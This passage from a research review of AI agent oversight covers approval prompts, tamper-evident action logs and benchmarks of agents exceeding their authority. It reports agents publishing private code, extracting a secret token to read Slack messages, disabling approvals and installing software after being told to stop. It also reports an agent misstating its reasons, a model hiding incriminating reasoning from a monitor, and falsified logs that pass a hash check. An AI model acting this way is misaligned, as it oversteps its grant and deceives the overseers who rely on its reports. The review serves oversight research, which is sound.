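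The commercial agents that Michael and Roesner tested in May and June 2026 mostly let users choose between frequent approval prompts and automatic review that they could barely inspect or control. In the Claude chatbot, a tool set to "Needs approval" still created an email draft without asking, because the software treated the user's request as permission. ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings for its remote browser. These details may have changed since the tests.

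One alternative is to let people set rules in advance for actions with certain consequences, such as spending money or deleting something. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who don't work in software. Participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned tasks, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

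One group allowed or denied each of the 18 actions. A second group decided only on the ten actions that a model referred to them, which included all seven oversteps. The third group first set rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence. The first group blocked 59.6% of the oversteps, the second blocked 53.9%, and the third blocked about 40%.

The rules did so little because people set 114 of the 140 to "ask", so they still had to decide when the agent was about to act. They then approved two-thirds of the oversteps they were asked about. Assignment was not fully random, because Yan later recruited extra people only for the group with rules. That group's result differed by a statistically reliable amount from that of the group that decided on every action, but not from that of the group helped by the model.

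Fatigue is unlikely to explain the approvals, because the session lasted only about 11 minutes. The second group saw just ten prompts, most of which deserved refusal, and still approved 46% of the actions that exceeded the assistant's authority. Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Approving an action extends the assistant's authority, so a person who wants the lounge pass has authorized it. That explanation is less convincing for the roughly one in three who let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet.

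Participants felt equally in control under all three designs, which makes satisfaction a poor measure of protection.

*Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform for comparing designs like these and tests six permission assistants on it. User input improved privacy and security, and added support reduced the mental effort of deciding, but no design was best in every case. The study used simulated users, which makes it easier to try many designs and to include behaviour such as permission fatigue, but the results depend on how closely the simulation matches real people.

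User studies of new interfaces tend to be small. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes ConLeash, which reuses an earlier approval only while later calls stay within set bounds. Its study had 16 participants, each of whom tried three comparison tasks with each interface. A study of that size can reveal confusing wording, but it can't establish how often people would approve a rare dangerous request.

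Other proposals change what the person reviews. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests that an agent finish a logical unit of work and then show all the changes, so that a reviewer can judge related actions together. This could help the manager notice that two otherwise acceptable orders duplicate each other. Reviewing in batches works only for changes that can wait or be undone, because a reviewer cannot block payments that have already gone out.

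### Which actions should wait for a person

The evidence against requiring approval for every step is fairly strong. Approval prompts take time, reviewers miss most of what they are meant to catch, and many users eventually turn the prompts off. A company that relies on these prompts may also believe they protect it when they barely work.

One mistake in a high-stakes action can do more harm than many interruptions. A person may also have information that no classifier can have, such as that the company is in a dispute with a supplier. Anthropic recommends auto mode but calls it "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and it repeated that advice in August.

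*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends matching oversight to each action's impact. Low-risk steps might need only a log and a check afterwards, while irreversible or ambiguous ones would need a preview or confirmation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a similar approach in OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser. Operator asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks entirely.

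The main objection is that someone must decide in advance which actions are high-stakes. Yan tested a language model that sorted tools by consequence from their descriptions. In a simulation with a "never" rule for each kind of action, the model failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rule should have blocked. Small actions can also add up to a large one, and the email that leaks one supplier's price to another looks like ordinary correspondence.

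Asking people less often may not make them much better at refusing dangerous commands, since the testers in Anthropic's study missed most of them even early in a session. Important requests probably also need to look different from routine ones and make the consequence clear. Salerno and colleagues found that 76.6% of respondents said they check more carefully when a request is to write, delete or gain privileges, which suggests that people will distinguish between requests if the prompt helps them.

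The company could require the manager's approval for a new payee, a change of bank details, any contract leaving the company, and orders above $10,000. The order threshold should apply to the total ordered from each supplier over a period, or the assistant could split a large order into small ones that need no approval. Each request should show the supplier, the amount, where the payee details came from, and whether the company can reverse the payment. The manager should be able to reject the whole approach as well as the single action, so that the assistant doesn't resubmit a slightly different version.

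### Professionals at their own work

No independent study has yet measured how well professionals review an agent's requests in their own jobs. Anthropic's testers were professionals in an artificial environment, and Yan's participants supervised imaginary errands. Salerno and colleagues studied working practitioners but relied on self-reports. They found no earlier study of how developers decide on individual requests as they come up during development.

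Self-reports are a weak measure of how closely people supervise an agent. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a small study of 12 users, found that people could describe paying less attention to an agent but might not notice it happening. Counting approval prompts would also miss some oversight. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes developers who anticipate failures, configure agents to avoid them, and revise plans before execution starts. A developer who has done that may have good reason to approve later requests quickly.

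An outside research group could adapt the planted-command method to ordinary work. Developers or purchasing managers would agree to receive occasional fake approval requests over several months, without knowing when they would come. The software would record each answer and never carry out the fake action. The researchers would randomly assign people to approve every step, only high-stakes steps, or only the steps a classifier refers to them. Some of the fake requests should be ordinary actions aimed at the wrong target.

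Researchers could estimate the share caught to within roughly ten percentage points by using about 100 fake requests in each group, with no more than one per person. Sending several requests to the same person would provide less information, because one person's answers tend to be similar. They should also record how much legitimate work each arrangement delayed or blocked, and how many participants had switched the prompts off by the end.

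## Keeping evidence that justifies an agent's authority

Suppose a supplier delivers 5,000 boxes and the manager remembers asking for 500. The company has to find out what the purchasing assistant ordered and who allowed it, then decide whether the assistant should keep its $200,000 limit. Action records, which are log entries of what the company authorized, what the assistant did and what happened as a result, help with the investigation. The decision about the limit depends on assurance evidence, meaning the test results and other findings that gave the company reason to trust the assistant. The company needs both, because even a complete log is no reason to trust a badly tested assistant, and good test results can't be used to find out who ordered the boxes.

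### The record of one order

To reconstruct the order, an investigator needs at least these fields.

| Field | Entry for the order | What stays unsettled without it |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The company, through its packaging manager | Whose authority the assistant used |
| Agent and model version | The exact versions of the assistant, its model and its tools | Whether the company had tested the agent that acted |
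| Grant version | The supplier list and limits in force at that moment | Which rules applied |
| Approval | Who approved this supplier, quantity and price, and when | Whether anyone approved this order or only an order |
| Call | The tool and every value the assistant passed to it | Whether the assistant asked for 500 or 5,000 |
| Effect | The order number and quantity the supplier accepted | What changed outside the company |
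| Outcome | Delivered, cancelled, duplicated or unknown | Whether the company owes money |

The entries also need a shared identifier, since the assistant, the authorization server and the supplier each write their own.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes coverage, the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, from fidelity, the share of needed fields that are kept for each action. A log that lists every order without its quantity has perfect coverage but lacks the field needed to settle the dispute over the boxes. The paper also proves that if a rule depends on a field that no relevant entry contains, nobody can determine from the log whether the agent complied, however many events it contains.

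Records of agents' actions often omit the evidence needed to show that those actions were authorized. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) describes tool histories that show an agent sent a message but not which request authorized the recipient. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) finds a similar gap in AIMS, a draft identity standard for agents that an IETF working group took up in September. The standard's minimum audit fields include the requested action but not values such as the recipient.

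Context can matter as much as the recorded fields. Nian and colleagues imagine an agent that tries to send an email, but a policy blocks it. The agent rewrites the message, and a person approves the second attempt. An investigator who sees only the sent message can't tell whether the agent fixed a problem or worked around a rule. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* therefore asks developers to log rejected plans as well as completed actions.

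### What a sealed log proves

Software can protect a log with a hash chain. A hash function *H* turns data into a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. If *e*ᵢ is the log's *i*th entry, the software stores

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ),

so each fingerprint depends on every earlier entry. Anyone who later edits the quantity in entry 3 must also recompute every fingerprint from *h*₃ onward. A digital signature adds proof of which key sealed the entries. The protection is cheap: Nian and colleagues report that a system that checked each tool call and wrote a signed, chained record of it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds.

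If the company controls both the log and the key, it can still rewrite the whole chain, so another party should hold a copy of the latest fingerprint. That copy makes it possible to check whether anyone has since changed the earlier entries, but not whether an action went unlogged or an entry was false when it was written.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, showed that a hash chain can verify even when the record it covers was false from the start. They gave aider, a harness for coding agents, a hash chain over its own record and then made it falsify that record as it ran. The chain verified in all 14 runs where aider left out the model's reply and in all 14 where it added a sentence the model had never produced.

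Ordinary software can lose entries from an agent's record even when nobody tampers with it. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sends three, SWE-agent rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Rejected replies were missing from the record in 19 of SWE-agent's 28 runs with one model. Across 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, Dai and colleagues found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent.

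Zhao and colleagues prove the limit in general by comparing two possible histories. In one, an agent takes two authorized actions. In the other, it also takes a third, unauthorized action and leaves it out of its log. The signed log is identical in both, so no sound method that reads only that log can conclude that every action was authorized.

A claim such as "every order had a grant" is much easier to disprove than to support. One authenticated order with no matching grant disproves it, as long as the list of grants is complete. Supporting it takes independent evidence about every order.

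Zhao and colleagues describe an invented firm that claims "a person approves every external email". For one email, the agent's chat window logged a user's confirmation, but the authorization server had no grant covering the recipient and attachment. The firm's policy required such a grant, so this email alone refutes the claim. For another email, the log entry listed no grant and the server had lost its own log for that hour. Zhao and colleagues class this email as undecidable, because a missing record does not prove that no grant existed.

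### A record the agent does not write

Independent evidence has to come from a system that the agent and its harness can't write to. Dai and colleagues used a language model to examine the source code of 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework. A model from a second company also found none.

The researchers built their own ledger outside the harness. It records every message between the harness and the model, every program the harness starts and every file it changes. Software then compares the ledger with the harness's own record. Items found only in the ledger were omitted from the harness's record, and items found only in the harness's record were invented or altered.

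The researchers fixed the comparison rules in advance and ran 84 new coding sessions. The comparison found 64 of 66 planted alterations, and the check for invented or altered entries flagged none of the 84 clean records. On an earlier set of 115 records, the comparison caught 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 clean records until the researchers added exemptions they had not specified beforehand.

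A harness might also send the model a false message, which then enters the ledger. In 14 runs, the researchers changed any failing test result to a passing one before the model or the ledger received it. The ledger's separate record of how each program ended exposed the change in all 11 runs that had a failure to hide.

This is strong evidence that an outside ledger works, though the tasks lasted at most seven minutes and ran under one honest operator. The purchasing company has an advantage over a coding team because its bank, mail gateway and suppliers already keep records that the assistant cannot edit. The company should check every order in the assistant's log against suppliers' confirmations, and do the same in reverse, because checking only the logged orders would miss any order the assistant left out.

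### Estimating what every log missed

If several logs are each incomplete, a company can sometimes estimate how many actions are missing from all of them. Ecologists use the same method, capture-recapture, to count fish. Let *n*₁ and *n*₂ be the numbers of actions in two logs and *m* the number that appear in both. The estimated total is

*N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*.

If the assistant's log holds 900 orders, the suppliers' confirmations cover 800, and 720 appear in both, the estimated total is 1,000 orders. The two lists together contain 980 different orders, so about 20 are probably missing from both.

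The formula assumes that an order missing from one list is no more likely than any other to be missing from the second. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) tested a version of the method on a system that replayed recorded agent sessions while the programs that carry its logs were killed and restarted. The 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs for integrity problems, and counting those as failures puts the rate just under the 90% target.

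The interval's accuracy depended largely on a record of the system's final state, such as which orders exist at the end. Without that record, the interval contained the true count in only 10 of the 277 runs.

The method can also fail with no sign in its output. In simulations where the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that leave no trace in the final state, the interval contained the true count only 19% of the time and was barely wider than before. Coverage also fell, to 76%, when the agent could run many actions from one script that the logs recorded as a single call. The assistant would create the same problem by uploading a spreadsheet of 50 orders. So an estimate of zero missing orders is a poor reason to raise the assistant's limit, though an estimate of 20 is still a good reason to investigate.

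### What investigators can rebuild

More complete logs help people diagnose failures. In the simulation in *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026), investigators could explain 79% of incidents with complete logs of the model's inputs and outputs, 37% with partial logs and none without logs. The incidents were synthetic, so the percentages depend on how the simulation modelled diagnosis.

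Dai and colleagues tested how well language models and people could read records of real agent runs. With the records, three language models named the fault the agent had worked on in 74–91% of runs, compared with 17% or less when they had only the final code. The readers were much worse at noticing that a record was false. One model flagged 49% of altered records and 5% of clean ones, while another flagged 85% of altered records but also 42% of clean ones. Panels of three people flagged 37% of altered records and 10% of clean ones. All three models also overstated how much of the evidence they cited rested on anything beyond the agent's own words, by 18 to 55 percentage points. A plausible account of what happened is therefore weak evidence that the record behind it is complete.

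What an investigator can recover about an agent's decision also depends on the vendor's log format. In *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions*, Solozobov (2026) checked six formats, including those for agents built with Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI tools, for seven kinds of information. An investigator could recover three to six of the seven, depending on the format, and most formats lacked the agent's reasoning. Solozobov used one worked example per format and was the only person to classify them, so the results show that formats differ but don't support ranking vendors.

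Even knowing what the agent read can be difficult. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) points out that the task, the harness and the model provider each supply part of the agent's context, and there may be no single party that holds all of it.

### An agent's own reasons

Asking an agent why it acted is a risky way to fill gaps in the evidence. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) documents a real incident in which an agent installed 107 unauthorized software components after another agent had told it to stand down, then attempted a command that needed administrator rights. In its message about the episode, the agent blamed a missing software dependency. Investigators learned about the installations from the system logs.

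Software can check some of an agent's stated reasons against independent records. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes comparing the calls an agent reports with the calls a separate program intercepted. It also proposes checking whether an agent that claims to have ruled out a cause ran the tool needed to do so. If the purchasing assistant claims to have chosen the cheapest of three quotes, its records should show that it opened all three before ordering, and the quote it chose should be the lowest.

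Passing that check doesn't prove that the explanation is true. The assistant could have opened all three quotes but chosen a supplier because its email was the most insistent, and that supplier happened to be the cheapest. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of OpenClaw, found that investigators can often trace an action back to a user's request through the session log. But a language model can respond differently to the same inputs, so even a complete set of inputs does not guarantee a unique explanation. A stated reason is most useful for deciding which records to check. It should never count as proof of authorization, which has to come from the grant.

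### Logging duties and draft standards

European law will soon require some of these records. Zhao and colleagues explain that Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to understand its limitations and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. An assistant that buys packaging probably falls outside both groups.

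Zhao and colleagues mainly criticize Article 12 for requiring recording without specifying which records would settle a given claim or who should write them. A company could comply and still be unable to show that a person approved each order. A log of approvals also doesn't show that the approver understood the request, which is the concern of Article 14. Zhao and colleagues suggest that, before anyone examines the logs, each company write down the exact policy, the period, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. Nobody has yet tested whether doing this helps auditors reach better verdicts.

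Standards for tracing actions across organizations are at an earlier stage. Flanagan reports that the IETF's San Francisco meeting included a session called Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability, or AUDIT. It was a "birds of a feather" session, which the IETF uses to explore whether a topic deserves a working group, so a standard is probably years away.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* warns that detailed logs can expose private messages, credentials and workers' activities to people who have no need to see them. Flanagan has similar concerns about delegation and notes that a service can confirm an agent's authority without knowing who granted it. For example, a supplier needs proof that a company authorized an order, but the name of the manager who authorized it can stay in the company's own log.

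### When valid evidence stops applying

Suppose the company gave the assistant its limit after a good test on last spring's model, and the vendor then replaces the model. The test report is still genuine, and nobody has found a mistake in it, but it describes a different agent. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, a paper from November, builds an authorization system around this difference. Evidence is valid if it is authentic and current. It is applicable if present conditions match the assumptions behind it. If *X*ₜ is the state of the agent and its surroundings at time *t*, the system may rely on a piece of evidence *e* only when

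Valid(*e*, *t*) ∧ Applicable(*e*, *X*ₜ).

If evidence passes, it supports claims such as "this agent trades safely without supervision". A policy then determines the agent's current authority from the supported claims, and that authority can never exceed a ceiling set by the principal. When evidence stops applying, the claims that rest on it lose support and the agent's authority shrinks. The authority can grow back when the evidence applies again or new evidence replaces it.

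The system gives each state of authority a version number, which rises whenever the authority expands or shrinks. In Shajari's example, the system approves a trading agent's order under version 41 and queues it. Before the order goes out, new evidence reduces the agent's trading limit, and the version becomes 42. Shajari's enforcement point compares the two numbers, rejects the order, and requires a full new authorization under version 42. A program that relied on the earlier approval would have sent the order. A system that checked only for policy edits or withdrawn credentials might have sent it too, because neither had occurred.

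Shajari tested the mechanism in one simulated trading system, using a regression suite (automated tests that check whether software behaves as specified). When the market moved from conditions covered by the agent's evaluation to unfamiliar ones, the agent's maximum order fell from $10,000 to $1,000 and it lost permission to trade live, although the agent and its credentials had not changed. Its authority was restored when the market returned to normal. In another test, the enforcement point rejected an order authorized under version 1 after version 2 had replaced it, and the order never reached the simulated broker. Changing a dashboard's colour theme did not affect authority, as intended.

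Another test gave two policies the same evidence after the market changed. The cautious policy capped orders at $1,000 and prohibited live trading, while the other capped them at $5,000 and kept live trading. Evidence can show that the old limit is no longer justified, but someone still has to decide the new one.

These tests show that the software follows its own rules. Shajari wrote both the rules and the tests, and told the system about each change directly, so the results don't measure how often real monitoring would miss one. People also have to declare which evidence depends on which conditions, and an agent keeps its authority if they forget a dependency. The broker was also simulated, and a real one that doesn't check version numbers could still accept an order sent just before the change.

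Shajari acknowledges that valid, applicable evidence can still mislead, because an agent that recognizes a test may behave differently in real use. Shajari also acknowledges that someone who can trigger false warnings could repeatedly strip an agent of its authority and halt legitimate work.

Nobody has compared Shajari's approach with simpler designs, either. The purchasing company could have a rule that cuts the order limit to $1,000 whenever the model changes, until the assistant passes its tests again. That rule would cover the most obvious case without a map of evidence and claims. Shajari's approach might be worth the effort for an agent with many sources of evidence and frequent changes, but the benefit has not been measured. Both designs depend on the same revocation mechanism, with the same delays, to enforce the lower limit.

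### Assessors inside the laboratories

A company that buys access to a model can't inspect how the developer trained or monitored it, so some of the company's assurance evidence has to come from others. OpenAI says in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that it has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, obtained wider access in early 2026. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies shared their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and told METR how they used and monitored AI internally. The companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined an Anthropic risk report. For that review, METR read five passages missing from the public version and tried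 to mark where its conclusions relied on non-public evidence.

The autumn agreements placed assessors inside the companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's, and compared them to examiners working inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) covers Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

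It matters that the developer has no veto, because good reports are less informative if the developer can suppress bad ones. Redactions and delays do less harm, but they can still deprive a customer of information it needs. If a report omits the model version or the tools the assessors tested, the customer can't tell whether the findings apply to its assistant. A delay can have the same effect if the developer has replaced the model by the time the report appears.

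The company should therefore ask which version the assessors examined, what access they had, and whether any redaction affects a conclusion. Even a full and favourable report would cover only the model and the developer's practices. The company is responsible for the assistant's tools, instructions and grant of authority, so it has to test that combination itself.

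## Testing whether agents stay within their authority when nothing stops them

When no effective check covers an action, as on a website without an agent sitemap, the company depends on the purchasing assistant to stay within its authority. A company that allows an agent this freedom usually makes one or more of four assumptions.

| Assumption | What the company would use it to justify | Verdict |
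|---|---|---|
| An agent stays within its grant unless someone attacks it | Checking only material from outsiders | Contradicted |
| A more capable model, or more reasoning, oversteps less | Buying a better model instead of stating the limits | Contradicted as a general rule |
| An agent asks when it is unsure | Leaving limits unstated | Mostly contradicted, although asking does help |
| An agent behaves alike throughout a long task | Granting a month's authority after a short test | Untested for long tasks |

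A test of these assumptions has to leave the forbidden action possible, because if software blocks an agent, we can't tell whether it would have held back on its own. SudoBench did this and gave some models explicit permission lists. In two benchmarks from autumn 2026, agents mostly have to work out the limits from an ordinary request, like the manager's request for cheap packaging.

### Contracts drawn from real cases

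*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, from October, presents AuthorizationBench, which draws on 44 documented cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions. The cases come from forums, news reports, legal documents and research papers. Each case becomes a contract (*I*, *C*, *O*), where *I* is the principal's instruction, *C* lists outcomes that would complete the task, and *O* lists the actions that exceeded the instruction in the original case.

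In one contract, a user asks an agent to diagnose a compilation error and consult a forum, but doesn't authorize it to post from the user's account. One agent exceeded its authority by publishing sensitive code in a forum reply, then completed the task by reporting the correct fix.

For *N* runs, the rate of overstepping is

(1/*N*) Σ 1[run *i* includes at least one action in *O*ᵢ],

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. A run with five oversteps counts the same as a run with one. An overstep that isn't on the list doesn't count at all, so the measured rate may be too low.

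The researchers added 242 variants by changing the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent, bringing the total to 286 tasks. The pressures include a vague instruction, an urgent item next to the assigned ones, and an authorized method that takes more steps than a forbidden shortcut. A small model carried out both the authorized and the forbidden steps to confirm that each was possible. During the tests, agents could contact a simulated user, who answered questions and refused any proposal to exceed the agent's authority.

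Four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3) attempted every task at low and high reasoning effort in three harnesses, for 6,864 runs in total. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness. Both models had helped build the tasks, so helping to build them evidently gave no consistent advantage. The harness also made a difference, with GPT-5.6 Sol overstepping in 13.5% of its runs in OpenAI's harness and 18.9% in Anthropic's.

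Agents exceeded their authority about as often in runs that completed the task (19.1%) as in runs that didn't (19.7%). A company that counts only successful orders would therefore learn almost nothing about how often its agents overstep.

Claude Opus 5.5 judged the runs, and a person who labelled 100 of them agreed with its verdict on overstepping in 97. In one disagreement, the principal had asked the agent to send performance dates to a booking agent, and the AI agent also sent the venue, city and ticket tier. The person counted this as an overstep, but Opus 5.5 did not. Cases like this limit how precisely any rate of overstepping can be measured.

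### Ordinary pressure without an attacker

The 19.2% includes 118 tasks, out of 286, in which an attacker plants text containing either an instruction to take the forbidden action or fake permission for it. The researchers therefore compared 87 pairs of tasks that share a setting and stakes but differ in the kind of pressure. Agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure, with no attacker, and in 17.6% under attack. The rate was higher under ordinary pressure for all four models and all three harnesses.

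This doesn't show that attackers are the smaller danger, because the benchmark, like the tests of Progent, used fixed attacks, and developers train models specifically to resist planted instructions.

The results in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* support the claim that the tested agents overstep their authority about one time in five in situations that encourage it. They don't support the paper's broader claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an overstep in one of them, because every test task was derived from a case in which an agent overstepped and contains some pressure to do so.

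Agents were not clearly more careful when the stakes were higher. In 91 pairs of tasks, they overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the forbidden action would cause direct harm and in 20.8% when it wouldn't. A test that treats each pair as one observation gives *p* = 0.12 for this difference. Treating all 2,184 matched runs as independent gives *p* = 0.002, but each pair of tasks accounts for 24 of those runs.

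Tasks in which overstepping causes no direct harm accounted for 36.6% of all oversteps, and a test that scores only harm would miss these. The paper classes several earlier benchmarks as tests of this kind, including ROGUE (Tien, Anand and colleagues, 2026), which looks for misbehaviour during ordinary computer use with well-meaning users. If so, an agent could score well on ROGUE despite having opened or changed things it had no authority to touch.

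### Tasks built to tempt

Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, present the Authorization Drift Benchmark, published in November. By drift they mean overstepping that comes from the agent's own pursuit of the user's goal, with no outside instruction. They describe an agent's boundary as *B* = (*D*, *T*, *S*, *H*), where *D* is the data it may access, *T* the tools it may use, *S* the scope of the task, and *H* how long its work may continue or leave something behind. A run drifts if

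Σ φ(*a*ᵢ, *B*) > 0,

where φ is 1 if action *a*ᵢ crosses the boundary and 0 if it doesn't.

In one task, a user named Priya asks an agent to create a scheduling poll, close it after at least four people have voted, and report the winning time. The task needs only three tool calls, but their results contain hints at further actions, such as a field marking a calendar invitation as recommended. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished the poll, then also sent invitations and saved a summary. It listed both as completed work and offered to post the result to Slack. Some users would welcome the invitations, but they went out in Priya's name to people she might not have wanted at the meeting.

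The benchmark has 648 such tasks, and the full study covers 13 models and 25,207 runs. The six models that completed at least 90% of their tasks drifted in 43–61% of runs. The most common kind of drift was reading data the task didn't need, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in 45% of its runs.

These rates are much higher than AuthorizationBench's, largely because of how Cao and colleagues chose the tasks. Two trial models each attempted every task four times. A task passed automatically only if at least two of the eight runs drifted and at least one carried out the steps the task required. If it failed, another model revised it, for example by strengthening a hint that agents had ignored. About 88% of the final tasks were revised at least once, and people reviewed any tasks that still failed after three rounds.

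Cao and colleagues therefore call the benchmark an "opportunity-conditioned stress test" and warn that it does not estimate how often drift occurs in ordinary use. Selecting tasks this way may also distort comparisons between models. One of the trial models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, later had the highest drift rate of all 13, at 60.5%. Choosing tasks on which it had already drifted probably contributed to its high rate.

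Some of the tasks are also defective. One person audited 20 of them, and only 12 passed all five checks. By the Wilson formula used earlier for Anthropic's classifier, the share of sound tasks in the whole benchmark could be from about 39% to 78%. All 20 audited tasks had a natural instruction and a consistent environment, but six had a faulty authorized route and six had faulty success criteria, with some tasks having both faults.

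A faulty route could force an agent to drift, but this can explain only a small part of the result. Eight models attempted each task up to 32 times, and for 86% of the tasks, at least one run succeeded without drifting. For only 35 of the 644 tasks analysed, some runs succeeded but all of those runs drifted. Agents often went beyond their authority even though they could usually have completed the task within it.

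### Overstepping in ordinary coding work

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test closer to everyday use. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past sessions, kept the earlier conversation in each, and had GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer GPT-6 Astra each produce a new final turn with simulated tools. A monitoring model checked these turns for serious misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. It flagged 73 of Sol's turns (0.135%) and 34 of Astra's (0.063%).

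Several of Astra's flagged actions were authorization failures. When a user asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, it extracted a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages. When asked only to set up an hourly helper agent for failing code checks, it allowed the helper every available action across its chat, source-control and task-system connections and turned off approval for each action.

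Serious cases therefore seem rare in ordinary work, at a rate hundreds of times lower than in the benchmarks. But the comparison is loose, because the flags cover only serious misbehaviour, including kinds unrelated to authorization, while the benchmarks also count small oversteps.

The halving from Sol to Astra may also overstate the improvement. The monitor judged each turn by the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there, so the monitor may have missed more of Astra's oversteps.

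### Whether better models overstep less

The two benchmarks' results appear to conflict on whether more capable models exceed their authority more. In the Authorization Drift Benchmark, models that complete more tasks also drift more, with a correlation of 0.86 across the 13 models. In AuthorizationBench, the correlation between task completion and overstepping is zero across 24 combinations of model, reasoning effort and harness.

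Much of the disagreement comes from which models the researchers tested. Cao and colleagues included models that completed as few as 27% of their tasks. The hints in their benchmark appear in the results of authorized steps, so a model that fails those steps may never see one. Llama-4-Maverick had both the lowest drift rate, 3%, and the lowest success rate.

The four models in AuthorizationBench completed 83–96% of tasks, so none was comparably weak. The six strongest models in the Authorization Drift Benchmark had nearly identical success rates, at 90–93%, but their drift rates ranged from 43% to 61%. Results from both benchmarks suggest that, among competent models, task success is a poor predictor of whether a model stays within its authority.

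The benchmarks also differ in how they tempt agents and what they count as a violation. AuthorizationBench imitates the pressures found in real cases and counts only the kinds of action that caused the original complaint. The Authorization Drift Benchmark has about six forbidden actions per task. It also counts some actions that the user never prohibited, such as reading more data than necessary, which breaks a rule based on European data protection law. A stronger model that looks for more context before answering would break that rule more often, which may add to the correlation.

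An agent can also score well on drift by doing very little. When Cao and colleagues put Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in a framework that separates planning from execution, its drift rate fell from 61% to 8%, but its success rate fell from 93% to 24%. The share of runs that succeeded without drifting fell from 37% to about 21%. The purchasing company should therefore track this share as well as the rate of overstepping.

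Increasing reasoning effort wasn't a reliable remedy either. In AuthorizationBench, it changed the overall rate only from 19.3% to 19.1%, but the effect differed by model. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%. Both changes are statistically significant, so a company can't assume that a setting that helps one model will help another.

Training aimed at the problem looks more promising. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to take care with consequential actions, then tested it in simulated workplace software with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. Unintended outcomes, such as unauthorized purchases or disclosures, occurred in 3.4% of Astra's runs and 18.8% of Sol's.

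OpenAI also gave both models extremely difficult hacking exercises and planted an easier target outside the assigned one. Sol attacked the planted target in 55.4% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, and Astra never did. Elsewhere, OpenAI reports a rate of 48% for Sol on what appears to be the same test.

Astra is also more capable than Sol, so this comparison can't separate the effects of its training and its general ability. Its intended successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, provides some evidence that capability alone doesn't explain the difference. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected the model to be much better at working without human help.

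On 28 September, less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a new model. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within authorized scope and the other on how it reported its own actions. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model was willing to go beyond the original request without checking back.

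OpenAI's decision shows that a developer will withhold a model partly for overstepping its authority, and that a newer version can lose some of its predecessor's improvement. A rule that the assistant must pass its tests again after a model change should therefore cover minor versions too. Neither AuthorizationBench nor the Authorization Drift Benchmark has results for GPT-6 Astra, so the evidence that it improved comes mainly from its developer.

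### What asking achieves

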